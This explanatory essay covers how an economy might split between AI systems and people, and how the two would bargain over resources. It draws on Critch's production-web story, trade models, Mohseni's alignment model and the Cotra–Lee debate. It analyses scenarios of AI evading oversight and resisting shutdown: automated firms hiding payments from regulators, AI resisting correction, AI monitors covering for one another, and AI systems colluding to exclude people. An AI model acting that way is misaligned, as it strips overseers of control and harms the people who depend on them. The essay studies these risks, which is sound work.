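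In one other world, the agents had no puzzles to solve. They sent 76 public messages but never transferred energy, which Zhang and Shang take as a sign that exchange needs productive work. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single world, and all six agents dropped out with energy left when they hit a separate limit on model calls, so they may have had little reason to ask for more.

The researchers supplied the puzzles, the energy accounts, the transfer tool and the elections, and the agents worked out how to use them. The agents started out identical, so they had few of the differences in ability that create comparative advantage, and they mostly exchanged help, credit or political support.

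The simulation included no people, so the agents could not choose between trading with each other and trading with people. An agent about to run out of energy might have bought it just as readily from a person. Researchers could test this by letting people and AI agents sell energy or puzzle solutions in the same market and set their own prices. They would need to word every seller's offer the same way, because language models tend to favour text that an AI wrote.

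## Could the economy split into an AI part and a human part?

If AI systems came to prefer dealing with each other, the economy might split in two, with AI systems buying from AI systems and people buying from people. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls the AI part the "production web".

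### Firms that buy from each other

In Critch's story, companies start by buying software that does part of a manager's job. It works well, so their rivals have to adopt it too, and before long it runs whole firms. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another because they can agree deals faster that way. Once factories full of robots join them, the group can make everything it needs without buying from outside companies. These firms give their human workers generous retirement packages and sell the public huge amounts of cheap goods.

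These firms switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow for them, and regulators lose the payment records that would show what the firms are doing. By the time people realise that the firms' goals don't include keeping humanity alive, everyone depends on the firms and nobody can shut them down. The firms eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

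Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in the third the banks also automate and keep up. All three end the same way, because any firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions falls behind. He concludes that fixing or closing one company might not be enough, and that governments and firms would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

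*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells the story and explains how the firms come to trade only with each other. An automated steel company asks hundreds of suppliers for a price on iron ore. Suppliers with human sales teams take hours or days to reply, while automated ones reply in seconds. Delays cost money, so within months the steel company buys only from automated suppliers. This would shut out slow sales teams, but not necessarily the other people at those suppliers, because a mine with human workers could have an AI agent send its quotes, much as agents in Project Deal sold things for Anthropic's employees.

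Scott Alexander imagined a simpler closed loop in *Ascended Economy* (2016). One company uses steel to make mining robots, another uses the robots to produce steel, and they trade with each other forever even though no person wants either product. But Alexander doubted that this would happen except by accident. He expected every firm to serve some human demand, at least indirectly, because the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. He also expected people to be the final shareholders. He worried more about long supply chains. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and its final customers, and each slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something that no customer would pay for.

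Alexander couldn't see why anyone would pay for a closed loop, but Xu (2026) has since proposed something close to one in *The Agent Economy*. AI agents would earn cryptocurrency and spend it on their own computing power and electricity, without a person handling the money. This would separate agents from human banks, but they would still have human customers and still pay the people who own the chips and power stations.

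A production web could therefore be almost fully automated and still serve people, provided that its profits reached human owners. In Critch's story, people stop benefiting because the firms' real goals are whatever their training happened to produce. Competition alone would take a long time to end the benefits to people. Suppose one firm pays 5% of its profits to its owners and reinvests the rest, while a rival with the same rate of return reinvests everything. When the rival has grown 1,000-fold, the first firm will have grown about 700-fold.

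In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch gave a personal estimate of about 35% for the chance of human extinction from the first AGI systems, and added another 50% for a gradual loss of control afterwards, most likely through industries that can sustain an economy without people. A commenter on the post objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder part would be agreeing that it was coming and what to do about it. There is also no sign of a production web in today's data, since few of the agents that earn money through x402 seem to spend it with one another.

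### Why an agent might refuse better goods

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* gives a mathematical model of a split. Each agent, human or AI, chooses what fraction of its money to spend with each seller and keeps to those fractions forever. An agent can also spend money on itself, and so keep it, by making something at home or buying from a supplier who spends all the money back with that agent. The total amount of money never changes, and a buyer always gets the same utility, or satisfaction, from each dollar spent with a particular seller.

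Money moves between agents until each agent's holdings settle. Each agent chooses its fractions to maximize its long-run utility per period.

Suppose there are two agents, A and B, with $1 between them. A spends a fraction p of its money on B's goods, and B spends a fraction q of its money on A's. Their holdings settle when equal amounts flow in each direction:

p × A's money = q × B's money

A therefore ends up with q ÷ (p + q) of the dollar. If A gets a units of utility per dollar from its own goods and b units from B's, then

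A's utility per period = q ÷ (p + q) × [p × b + (1 − p) × a]

Suppose A and B have one dollar between them, and B spends everything it has on A's goods. A gets 1 unit per dollar from its own goods and 1.8 from B's. If A buys only from B, it holds 50 cents on average and gets 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 per period. If A never buys from B, it ends up with the whole dollar and gets 1. Mixing the two gives A something in between. A is therefore better off refusing B's goods, even though they are 80% better than its own.

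Buying everything from B halves the money A holds, so B's goods have to be at least twice as good to make up for it. A's goods must meet the same test for B. If either side's goods are less than twice as good for the other, the only equilibrium is one in which they never trade.

This outcome can be bad for both of them. Suppose B is in the same position as A, and each starts with 50 cents.

| | B buys only from A | B never buys from A |
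|---|---|---|
| A buys only from B | A 0.9, B 0.9 | A 0, B 1 |
| A never buys from B | A 1, B 0 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |

A and B have the same problem as Bill and Rose did with their caps, and each gets 0.5 when it could have had 0.9. They would trade if they could commit to buying from each other, as programs that read each other's code might be able to do.

The test is even harder to pass when the other side spends less. If B spends only half its money on A, B's goods must be three times as good as A's own before A will buy only from B. In general, if B spends a share q of its money on A, its goods must be (1 + q) ÷ q times as good. If B buys nothing from A, no level of quality is high enough, because the money A spends on B never returns to A. The model's main result about people and AI follows from this.

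### Two AI systems and two people

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* then adds more agents. Suppose there are two powerful AI systems and two people, and that every buyer gets more utility per dollar from either AI system than from either person. The paper's Theorem 6 states that the AI systems and the people never trade with each other in any equilibrium. The proof has two steps:

1. An AI system that spends money on a person could spend it on itself instead. It would keep the money and get more utility from each dollar, so it never buys from people.
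2. Since no money comes back from the AI systems, a person who kept buying from them would eventually have none left. People therefore don't buy from AI systems either.

The two people can still trade with each other, and so can the two AI systems. The AI systems are useless to the people, as the paper's title suggests, but they don't harm them. People are exactly as well off as they would be if the AI systems did not exist, which is the no-interaction baseline. But the model contains no land or energy for the two groups to compete over. A later section covers the danger of such competition.

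A person who cares only about the distant future would refuse even an extremely good AI product. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) considers people who also care about the present. Its example has two people, one AI system and a single unit of money. Whoever holds the money spends it in each period.

| Who holds the money | Utility from buying from the AI system | Utility from buying from a person |
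|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 5 |
| Second person | 80 | 100 |
| AI system | 1,000 (doing the work itself) | 30 |

The AI system always keeps the money. If the first person buys from it, they get 100 once and never have money again. If they buy from the second person, they get only 5, but the second person then buys something from them and the money comes back two periods later. They can repeat this forever, which is worth

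5 ÷ (1 − γ²)

where γ is how much a person values utility one period from now compared with the same utility today. This comes to more than 100 if γ is above about 0.975. For a sufficiently patient first person, the two people therefore trade only with each other, even though the first person could get 20 times as much from a single purchase from the AI system.

The patience required depends on how long a period is. If a period is a month, the first person has to value utility a year away at about 74% of the same utility today, which doesn't take much patience. If a period is a year, they have to value it at 97.5%.

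The example works because the money comes back so quickly. Suppose instead that it passes through a circle of 120 people, one each month, so that it takes ten years to return, and that everyone faces the first person's choice between 100 and 5. To keep buying from people, each person would have to value utility ten years away at more than 95% of the same utility today, and trust the other 119 to do the same. In a country of millions, almost nobody would turn down a much better product in the hope of getting the money back. People would be more likely to buy from the AI systems until they ran short of money, unless a law or a shared custom stopped them.

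The second person's preferences matter too, because this person gets more from the first person than from the AI system and so would have bought from a person anyway. If both people preferred the AI system by 100 to 5, trading with each other could still be an equilibrium. But there would be another equilibrium in which each spends the money on the AI system because they expect the other to.

### What if prices can change?

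In a real economy, people who couldn't sell anything to AI systems could lower their prices. Neither model allows this, because the utility a buyer gets from each dollar is fixed.

In the earlier example, an AI system gives up two designs to cook a meal. If a design sells for $1, cooking a meal costs the AI system $2. A person who charges $3 for a meal will sell it nothing, which is consistent with Theorem 6. If the person charges $1.50, buying the meal is cheaper for the AI system than cooking it, and the theorem's assumption that AI offers every buyer a better deal on everything is false. The person can gain at any price above 50 cents. Comparative advantage works through price cuts like this one, which the theorem's assumption rules out.

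The doubling rule also makes trade look harder than it is. Both sides gain from trading meals at any price between 50 cents and $2, but $1 is the only price at which each gets at least twice as much for its money as it would alone. At $1.50, the AI system gets only a third more meals for its money than it would by cooking, so under the rule it would refuse.

The rule is so strict because an agent that collects twice as much money gets twice as much utility from its own goods. But extra money doesn't help anyone cook faster. If money piled up among AI systems, the prices of their goods would probably rise relative to the prices of human-made goods, until some of the human-made goods became a bargain for the AI systems. The two groups might then start trading again.

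The assumption that the amount of money is fixed also matters, because a government could give people new money to replace what they had spent on AI products. People who owned shares in AI companies would also get some of that spending back as dividends. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* leaves a growing money supply and different types of product for future work.

The theorem is therefore more useful for describing a split than for predicting one. It applies if AI systems have no reason to buy from people even at the lowest price people can accept. That could happen if dealing with people costs more than it saves, or if people would have to work for less than they need to live on.

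The equation for money flows is useful even when prices can change. In Critch's story, the automated firms sell cheap goods to people but need nothing from them. People can keep paying for those goods only if money comes back to them some other way, such as pensions, dividends, rent or tax-funded payments. Otherwise, once people have spent their savings, they can get the goods only if the firms give them away.

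### Open and sealed markets

A split could also be deliberate. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sorts markets for AI agents by how freely money, goods and shocks pass between them and the human economy. It calls an open market "permeable" and a sealed one "impermeable".

"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that a large market of AI agents, open to the human economy, will develop if nobody plans otherwise. A completely open market would be the existing economy with AI agents taking part in it. People could buy what the agents produced and try to sell to them, so a split would happen only if agents kept choosing each other. The split could reverse whenever a person offered an agent a better deal.

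Connection to this market would carry risks. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have made share prices collapse suddenly. A similar failure among AI agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. Agents could also negotiate far more often than people do, so people with better agents might gain a little each time and end up much richer.

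Sealing the market would contain a crash, but it would also keep the agents' work from reaching people. The result would resemble the split in Theorem 6. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fully sealed market would be useless. Such a market could still be a safe place to test agents before they deal with the public.

They are more interested in a partial barrier. Agents could trade in a currency of their own, which people could exchange for ordinary money under rules and with some human oversight. A company might buy some of this currency to pay for its agents' computing time. The agents could trade at full speed among themselves, while the limits on exchange slowed the spread of any crash.

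Critch's automated firms also use separate currencies, but this hides their activities from regulators. A separate currency can protect people only if they control the exchange and can see what the agents do with the money.

No company or government could create such a barrier alone, because how open the market is depends on what everyone does. A company that kept its agents behind the barrier might lose business to one that didn't. Similarly, a person who bought only from other people would give up better products while their neighbours enjoyed them.

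Even a well-designed barrier would separate only the money, so the agents could still compete with people for energy and land.

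## What share could people bargain for?

In the meal example, both sides gain at any price between half a design and two designs, which leaves open who gets most of the benefit. The same question arises on a much larger scale if people and AI systems have to divide land, energy and everything else they both use. In bargaining theory, the answer depends mainly on how each side would fare without a deal.

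### How a bargain divides the gains

The standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, predicts that two sides will agree on the deal where their gains over their disagreement points, multiplied together, give the largest product. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives this rule from a few conditions. Two sides in the same position should do equally well, they should never settle for a deal if another would be better for both, and removing options they would not have chosen should not change the deal. Nash assumed that both sides are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of what the other wants.

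Suppose the price of a meal is P designs. The AI system gains 2 − P, because it would have to give up two designs to cook the meal, and the person gains P − 0.5. Nash's rule picks the price that maximizes the product of these gains, which is 1.25 designs, so each side gains 0.75 of a design. When both sides value their gains in the same money, the rule always splits the profit equally.

The price moves if either side has a better alternative:

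| What happens without a deal | Least the person would accept | Most the AI system would pay | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| The person sells the meal to a neighbour for 1 design | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The AI system buys a meal from another AI system for 1 design | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The neighbour's offer raises the price by a quarter of a design, even though the person never sells to the neighbour. But Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that an alternative affects the deal only if someone would leave to take it. A person who can get 1.25 from the AI system has no reason to leave for 1, so on this view the price would stay at 1.25. If the neighbour paid 1.5, the AI system would have to match it. Their prediction did well in an experiment.

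In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two sides who take turns making offers. The result comes close to Nash's split if the disagreement point, meaning what each side is assumed to get without a deal, reflects why they want to settle, either because waiting leaves them worse off or because the talks might collapse. If this analysis is right, what each side lives on while it holds out for better terms may matter more than who else it could trade with. Someone who will run out of food in a week is in a weak position against an AI system that can wait for years.

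People don't press their advantage as hard as bargaining theory predicts. *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) reports an experiment in which changing either person's disagreement payoff (what they get if there is no deal) moved the outcome only about half as far as predicted. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain this. An AI system that didn't care about people might not hold back in this way.

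### How a deal can help both sides and still leave people worse off

Nash's 1950 theory covers cases where neither side can affect the other without its consent. If they fail to reach a deal, both end up where they started, so the disagreement point is the same as the no-interaction baseline, and neither would accept less. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to cases where the two sides can threaten each other, which can make the disagreement point much lower.

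Suppose a farmer grew enough for 10 meals a day before AI. An AI system can now outbid the farmer for most of the land, so without a deal the farmer would have only 2 meals a day. If the farmer agrees to help run the land, the two sides together gain the equivalent of 6 more meals a day. They split the gain equally, so the farmer ends up with 5 meals a day. That is half of what the farmer had before AI, even though both sides were right to accept, nobody used force, and no other deal would have been better for both.

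In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argued that fair bargains could not start from such a position, because nobody should be able to improve their starting position by making someone else worse off. By this standard, the farmer should start from 10 meals, and any fair deal would leave them with more. Gauthier also argued that cooperation without this rule tends to be unstable, partly because it depends on one side having better technology. But an AI system that expected to keep its technological lead would have little reason to worry about this instability.

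### A model of people and AI dividing resources

Mohseni built a model to find out when people would end up better off than they were before AI. It treats all people as one side, all AI systems as the other, and everything they could divide as one unit of resources.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human share | x | The fraction of resources that people get; the AI gets the rest |
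| Human productivity | s | How much people can do with their resources, set at 1 before AI |
| Capability | κ | How much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources |
| Independence | θ | The fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without anything people supply |
| Alignment | α | How much weight the AI puts on people's payoff, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing else matters to it) |
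| Cost of conflict for people | δ | The fraction of their payoff before AI that people lose if bargaining fails |
| Cost of conflict for the AI | γ | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
| Bargaining power | p | The AI's other advantages in bargaining, such as patience and speed, from 0 to 1 |

The AI reaches its full productivity only if people get enough resources to keep up the work and institutions it relies on. The payoffs in Mohseni's calculations are

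people's payoff = 1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × AI's goal output + α × people's payoff

People's payoff rises with their share of resources, but each extra bit helps them less than the one before. Before AI, they have all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. To get the same payoff after AI arrives, they need their productivity times their share to equal 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, for instance through better crops and medicines, people need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

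The agreement follows Nash's rule, except that bargaining power gives one side's gain more weight than the other's.

### While AI still needs people

An AI with no alignment gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. Suppose its capability is 100, people need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before, and a tenth is also enough to sustain the human work the AI relies on.

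| AI's independence | AI's output without people | AI's output if people get a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 90 |

The AI is willing to give people a tenth only while its independence is below 0.9. This limit does not depend on the AI's capability, because making it ten times as capable would multiply every number in the last two columns by ten and leave its choice the same. If sustaining human work took a fifth of the resources, the limit would be 0.8.

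Comparative advantage does not remove this limit. It implies that people can add something to what the AI produces, so independence is below 1. But people stay as well off as before only if what they add is worth more to the AI than the resources they need.

People might keep this kind of leverage even against an AI that could take what they make. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that wants zinc that people produce. The AI steals any large surplus they produce in advance, but if they produce only what they need to live on, there is little to steal. The AI then does better by paying them first and waiting for the zinc, as long as it values the later delivery enough. This does not protect people once the AI can get zinc as cheaply without them.

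People would then have to rely on their ability to cause damage. Suppose they could destroy 20 units of output if bargaining failed. For an AI with a capability of 100, that is a fifth of its output, so even a fully independent AI would rather give up a tenth of its resources than fight. If its capability grew to 1,000, the same damage would be only 2% of its output, and the AI would no longer give up a tenth of its resources to avoid it. Mohseni does not count such a peace as mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

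### People can lose before the limit

An AI that is willing to give people a tenth may still be able to give them less. The table shows what people get from the bargain in several cases. These cases still assume no alignment and a human productivity of 10, but human work now takes only a twentieth of the resources to sustain. They also assume that conflict causes no losses except any damage to what people have.

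| AI's independence | AI's bargaining power | What people lose if bargaining fails | Human share | People's payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Half | 18% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Everything | 15% | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | Half | 9% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Half | 8% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | Almost 1 | Half | 5% | 0.39 |

In the first case, people get less than a fifth of the resources, but those resources are so productive that people are better off than before AI. In the last three cases they are worse off, even though the AI's independence is still below 0.9 and it would have been willing to give them a tenth of the resources.

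In the bottom row, the AI pays people only what it takes to keep them working. Mohseni proves that this happens no matter how much the AI depends on them. Once the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get the higher of that minimum and their disagreement payoff, which is what they would have if the deal failed. If a failed deal would leave people no worse off than before AI, they could always refuse and keep what they had then.

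Mohseni also proves that people's share never goes up when the AI becomes more independent, when it gains bargaining power or when people would lose more from a failed deal. In one example, all three increase together, and people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before. An agreement that gives them this much remains possible until the AI's independence reaches two thirds. But they start getting less than this when its independence reaches about one third, because by then the AI has more bargaining power and people would lose more from a failed deal.

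To check that this result was not specific to one example, Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. Without any alignment, an agreement that would benefit both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining led to one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values Mohseni chose, so they don't measure how likely either outcome is in reality.

### Once AI needs nothing from people

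Once people have no leverage left, they depend entirely on the AI's alignment. Suppose a fully independent AI has a capability of 10 and people need a tenth of the resources. Leaving them that tenth costs the AI 1 unit of output and gives people a payoff of 0.632. The AI is willing to do this only if

α × 0.632 ≥ (1 − α) × 1

which means that its alignment must be at least 0.61. For any capability κ and any share x that people need, the requirement is

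α ≥ κx ÷ (κx + 0.632)

At a capability of 1,000, the same tenth costs the AI 100 units of output, and the alignment required rises to 0.99.

This is a minimum, whatever rule the two sides use to divide the gains. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it effectively chooses people's share, and it stops giving once the next bit of resources is worth more to it than to them. In that case, it needs an alignment of 0.73 at a capability of 10, and more than 0.99 at 1,000. Mohseni also compared Nash's rule with two others, one that gives both sides equal gains and one that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the AI's independence was above 0.8, the typical alignment required was between 0.96 and 0.97 under all three rules.

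The 0.99 figure depends on the choice of units, so it is not the share of an AI's decisions that must be good for people. If the AI makes paperclips, counting them in boxes instead of one by one would give a different alignment for the same behaviour. But once the units are fixed, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

Training could also produce an AI that cares about something easy to measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. If that measure captured only half of any change in people's payoff, an AI with an alignment of 0.9 would bargain as though its alignment were 0.82.

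### What if people become more productive too?

The rise from 0.61 to 0.99 assumes that people always need a tenth of the resources. But the AI's inventions could also make people more productive, so that they need fewer resources. If human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the share people need shrinks just as fast, and the output the AI gives up to provide it stays the same.

| AI's capability | Minimum alignment if human productivity stays at 10 | If it always equals capability | If it rises with capability to 100 and then stops |
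|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

In the middle case, even an AI with nearly all the bargaining power never needs an alignment above 0.73. People would need an ever smaller share of the world's resources, and a moderately caring AI would provide it.

Mohseni accepts this but doubts that human productivity can keep up forever. People need food, land and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. If there is such a minimum, the last column is more realistic, and the requirement is only delayed. The delay could still be valuable if it gave people time to learn to align AI better.

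Growth does not help people if a fully independent AI has no alignment at all. Like the billionaire in Yudkowsky's example, it would have no reason to give away even a tiny amount it could easily spare.

### Will AI goals be insatiable?

The requirement approaches 1 only if a more capable AI keeps finding more uses for resources. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. The usual argument is that almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use another tonne of steel, but one whose goal is to make a million has little use for steel once it has made them.

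An AI might also value its achievements as a fraction of what it could have achieved. It would then give up a tenth of its goal by leaving people a tenth of the resources, whatever its level of capability, and the minimum alignment would stay at 0.14. When Mohseni reran the 16,384 combinations with goals of this kind, none required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with 42% when the goals were insatiable.

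Developers might be able to choose which kind of goal an AI has. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that AI should satisfice (aim for enough of something) rather than optimise (aim for as much as possible). It argues that training AI on the idea of endless growth could lead a superintelligent system to treat people as resources for its own expansion. This is a reason to want satiable goals, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that a trained system has them.

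Even an AI with modest goals may need some alignment if people care about being able to correct it. A correction might stop the AI from pursuing its goal, so it has a reason to resist. Suppose people put a fifth of their total weight on control, and an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would otherwise achieve 80% of its goal. If full human control meant a 10% chance of being corrected, the AI would need an alignment of at least 0.29 to accept that control, and at least 0.67 if the chance were 50%. The AI therefore needs more alignment to accept more effective oversight, but the alignment required does not grow with its capability.

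### How soon could AI do without people?

Mohseni's assumption that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable has precedents in biology. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, the structures that supply them with energy. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. But if technology keeps creating new tasks that only people can do, AI might never become fully independent.

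Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tries to forecast a similar milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She asks when AI systems could survive and keep multiplying if every person died. They would need to run the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on, and repair everything that broke. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

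The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to need people for much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he put the chance that AI will stop needing people within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never will. His main reason is that physical work is hard to automate completely. Robots still have much worse hands than people, and a robot that breaks down every week is too expensive to use. Small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he reported on them, but six years later they still hadn't. He also doubts that textbooks contain everything AI would need to know. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

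Cotra replied that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited mainly by their intelligence, which is improving quickly, and less by their bodies. Neither of them has measured how far the process has gone. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track that number.

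In Mohseni's model, an AI could need very few people and still have almost no independence. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. If nothing could run without that last 1%, the AI's independence would still be close to zero. A deal could then leave people very well off, but they would lose their leverage quite suddenly once robots learned to do the last few tasks.

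An AI that could survive without people might still produce much more with their help. If it could produce only 60% of its full output alone, its independence would be 0.6, and it would still be willing to give people a tenth of the resources.

Cotra points out that most people could also lose their leverage early. If AI needed only a few thousand workers, it might be able to coerce that many or find enough volunteers, whatever everyone else wanted.

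### Is each side really one party?

Neither people nor AI systems bargain as a single party today. AI systems might compete for human help, and people might undercut each other to supply it, which the next section covers. AI systems that care less about people might keep more resources and so spread faster than those that care more, unless someone reliably penalises them.

AI systems might also prefer a deal that leaves people out. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives a three-player example that isn't about AI but fits this case well. If all three players look after themselves, each gets 3 points. If the first two cooperate with each other, they get 5 each. Applying Nash's rule to all three would give the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, because the first two can help the third a great deal and get very little in return. The first two would therefore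 do better to deal only with each other, which leaves the third with 3. If AI systems were the first two players and people were the third, people would miss out on the gains but be no worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

In another of Treutlein's examples, the third player does get hurt. It has 15 points while the other two pursue separate goals, because it happens to benefit from what each of them does. When those two work towards a shared goal instead, they each go from 5 points to 8, and the third player drops from 15 to 5. AI systems could harm people in this way without threats or hostility, by agreeing among themselves to stop doing something people relied on.

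Some people are also better placed to bargain than others. Mohseni considers a case in which 5% of people control something the AI depends on, such as the supply of chips. This group stays above its old position without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when the AI's independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose 80% of their old payoff in a conflict, compared with 20% for the group in control. When Mohseni gave everyone the same bargaining power and loss from conflict, the rest of the population needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

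## Does it help people if many AI systems compete?

People might get better terms if several AI systems competed for what people supply, but with more than two parties, some can also make a deal that leaves the others out. Suppose there are two AI systems, A and B, and one person.

| Who works together | What they make |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 1 |
| A alone, or B alone | 40 |
| The person and one AI system | 55 |
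| A and B | 100 |
| All three | 110 |

The three make the most when they all work together, so they have to decide how to divide the 110. Economists have two standard tools for this.

The core is the set of splits that no group can improve on by leaving. The person can make 1 alone, so they must get at least 1. A and B can make 100 without the person, so those two must get at least 100 between them, which leaves the person at most 10. The person's share can be anything from 1 to 10.

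The Shapley value instead pays each party its average contribution. Imagine that the three join one at a time, and that every order is equally likely:

- If the person joins first, they add 1.
- If they join second, they raise one AI system's output from 40 to 55, so they add 15.
- If they join last, they raise the total from 100 to 110, so they add 10.

The average is 26 ÷ 3, or 8.67.

Now suppose that A and B learn to make 109 together and nothing else changes, including the person's productivity. All three together still make 110. But A and B will leave unless they get at least 109 between them, so the person gets exactly 1 in the core, which is what they could make alone. The person's Shapley value falls only to 17 ÷ 3, or about 5.67.

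The Shapley value stays higher because it averages over every order in which the parties could join, including those where the person joins an AI system that has no other partner. Those cases account for 5 of the 5.67. The core is the better guide to a market where parties can leave, because neither AI system would work alone when it could work with the other. If the person insisted on 5.67, A and B would have 104.33 to share, and they could get 109 without the person. Averaging over every order may be a good way for a court to divide something by contribution when nobody can leave.

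This assumes that any group can make and keep an agreement. If A and B couldn't trust each other enough to work together without the person, they would make only 80 between them, and the person could get up to 30. Anything that helps AI systems commit to deals with each other, such as reading each other's code, could therefore lower people's share even if nobody becomes less productive.

### When AI systems bid for people

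Competition helps the person most when A and B are rivals. Suppose the two AI systems have no joint project, and the person can work with only one of them. Each system makes 40 alone and 55 with the person, so hiring the person adds 15. If A offers 8, B can offer 9 and still gain. The bidding stops at 15, because at that price the winner gains nothing from hiring the person.

| Who is in the market | What each person gets |
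|---|---|
| One AI system and one person | Between 1 and 15 |
| Two AI systems and one person | 15 |
| One AI system that needs one worker, and two people | 1 |
| Two AI systems that can each make 54 alone, and one person | 1 |

In the last row, the person adds only 1 to what an AI system could make alone, and a hundred more bidders would not change that.

Mohseni proves a general version of this in the two-party model from the previous section. Several AI systems bid for the whole human population, which can work with only one of them. The winner can produce at full capacity, while a loser produces only what its independence allows. The systems keep bidding until the human share of resources equals one minus the AI's independence.

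Competition between AI systems can make a real difference to people. At an independence of 0.85, people get 15% of the resources with competition, compared with 9% from a single AI in an earlier example. They needed 10% to be as well off as before AI, so competition would leave them better off than before. At an independence of 0.95, they would get only 5% even with competition, because competition can get people the full value of what they supply but can't make AI systems need it.

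The bidders also have to be separate parties. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as one. The French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, reported in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. This concentration is less of a problem while agents serve different principals, as in Project Deal. If the models had goals of their own, the three companies' models might act as only three bidders.

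### When people bid against each other

The third row of the table shows the opposite problem. Suppose an AI system would lose a fortune without a repair crew, which any one of ten identical towns could supply. Each town had 10 meals a day per person before AI and would have only 2 without a deal. If one town asks for 8 meals, another can win the job by asking for 7. The towns undercut each other until the price reaches 2 meals, so even the winning town is no better off than it would be without a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the input. If one town would have 2 meals without a deal and the others 3, the winner still gets no more than 3.

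The result depends on the towns having more crews than the AI needs. If the AI needed all ten, any one of them could demand a higher price. The towns could also negotiate together. Mohseni gives a coalition that jointly controls the input as an example of a seller nobody can undercut. The coalition would have to stop its members from making separate deals. Competition law usually forbids companies from fixing prices together, though many countries make an exception for trade unions.

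Chips and data centres are the most obvious inputs that AI systems can't do without, and some researchers have proposed governing AI by controlling these inputs. Mohseni agrees that this would preserve leverage over AI, but the leverage would belong to whoever controlled the supply. A chip company could demand a high price from AI systems while a cook in the same city got nothing. People's average income could then be higher than before AI even if most people were poorer. Mohseni compares this to states that depend little on their citizens' taxes, which research by Michael Ross suggests tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

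Even the owners of chips and data centres have leverage only if their customers can't go elsewhere. Someone with one data centre among thousands is in much the same position as one of the ten towns. A company that makes a chip nobody else can make has far more leverage, until a rival catches up or AI systems can run the whole supply chain themselves.

### Competition can favour AI systems that give less

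Competition may also affect which AI systems survive. Suppose some AI systems leave people a tenth of their resources, while selfish ones leave people nothing, and each system grows in proportion to what it keeps. In Mohseni's model, the selfish systems take over unless penalties take at least a tenth of their resources on average. If a system loses half its resources when caught, monitors need to catch at least one in five selfish systems. This becomes harder if the monitors are AI systems, because a selfish monitor may not report the others.

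Another problem is that even if every AI system cares about people a little, each would prefer that another system provide for them. Systems that care more give more, so they grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that if even one system with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below the amount they need to be as well off as they were before AI.

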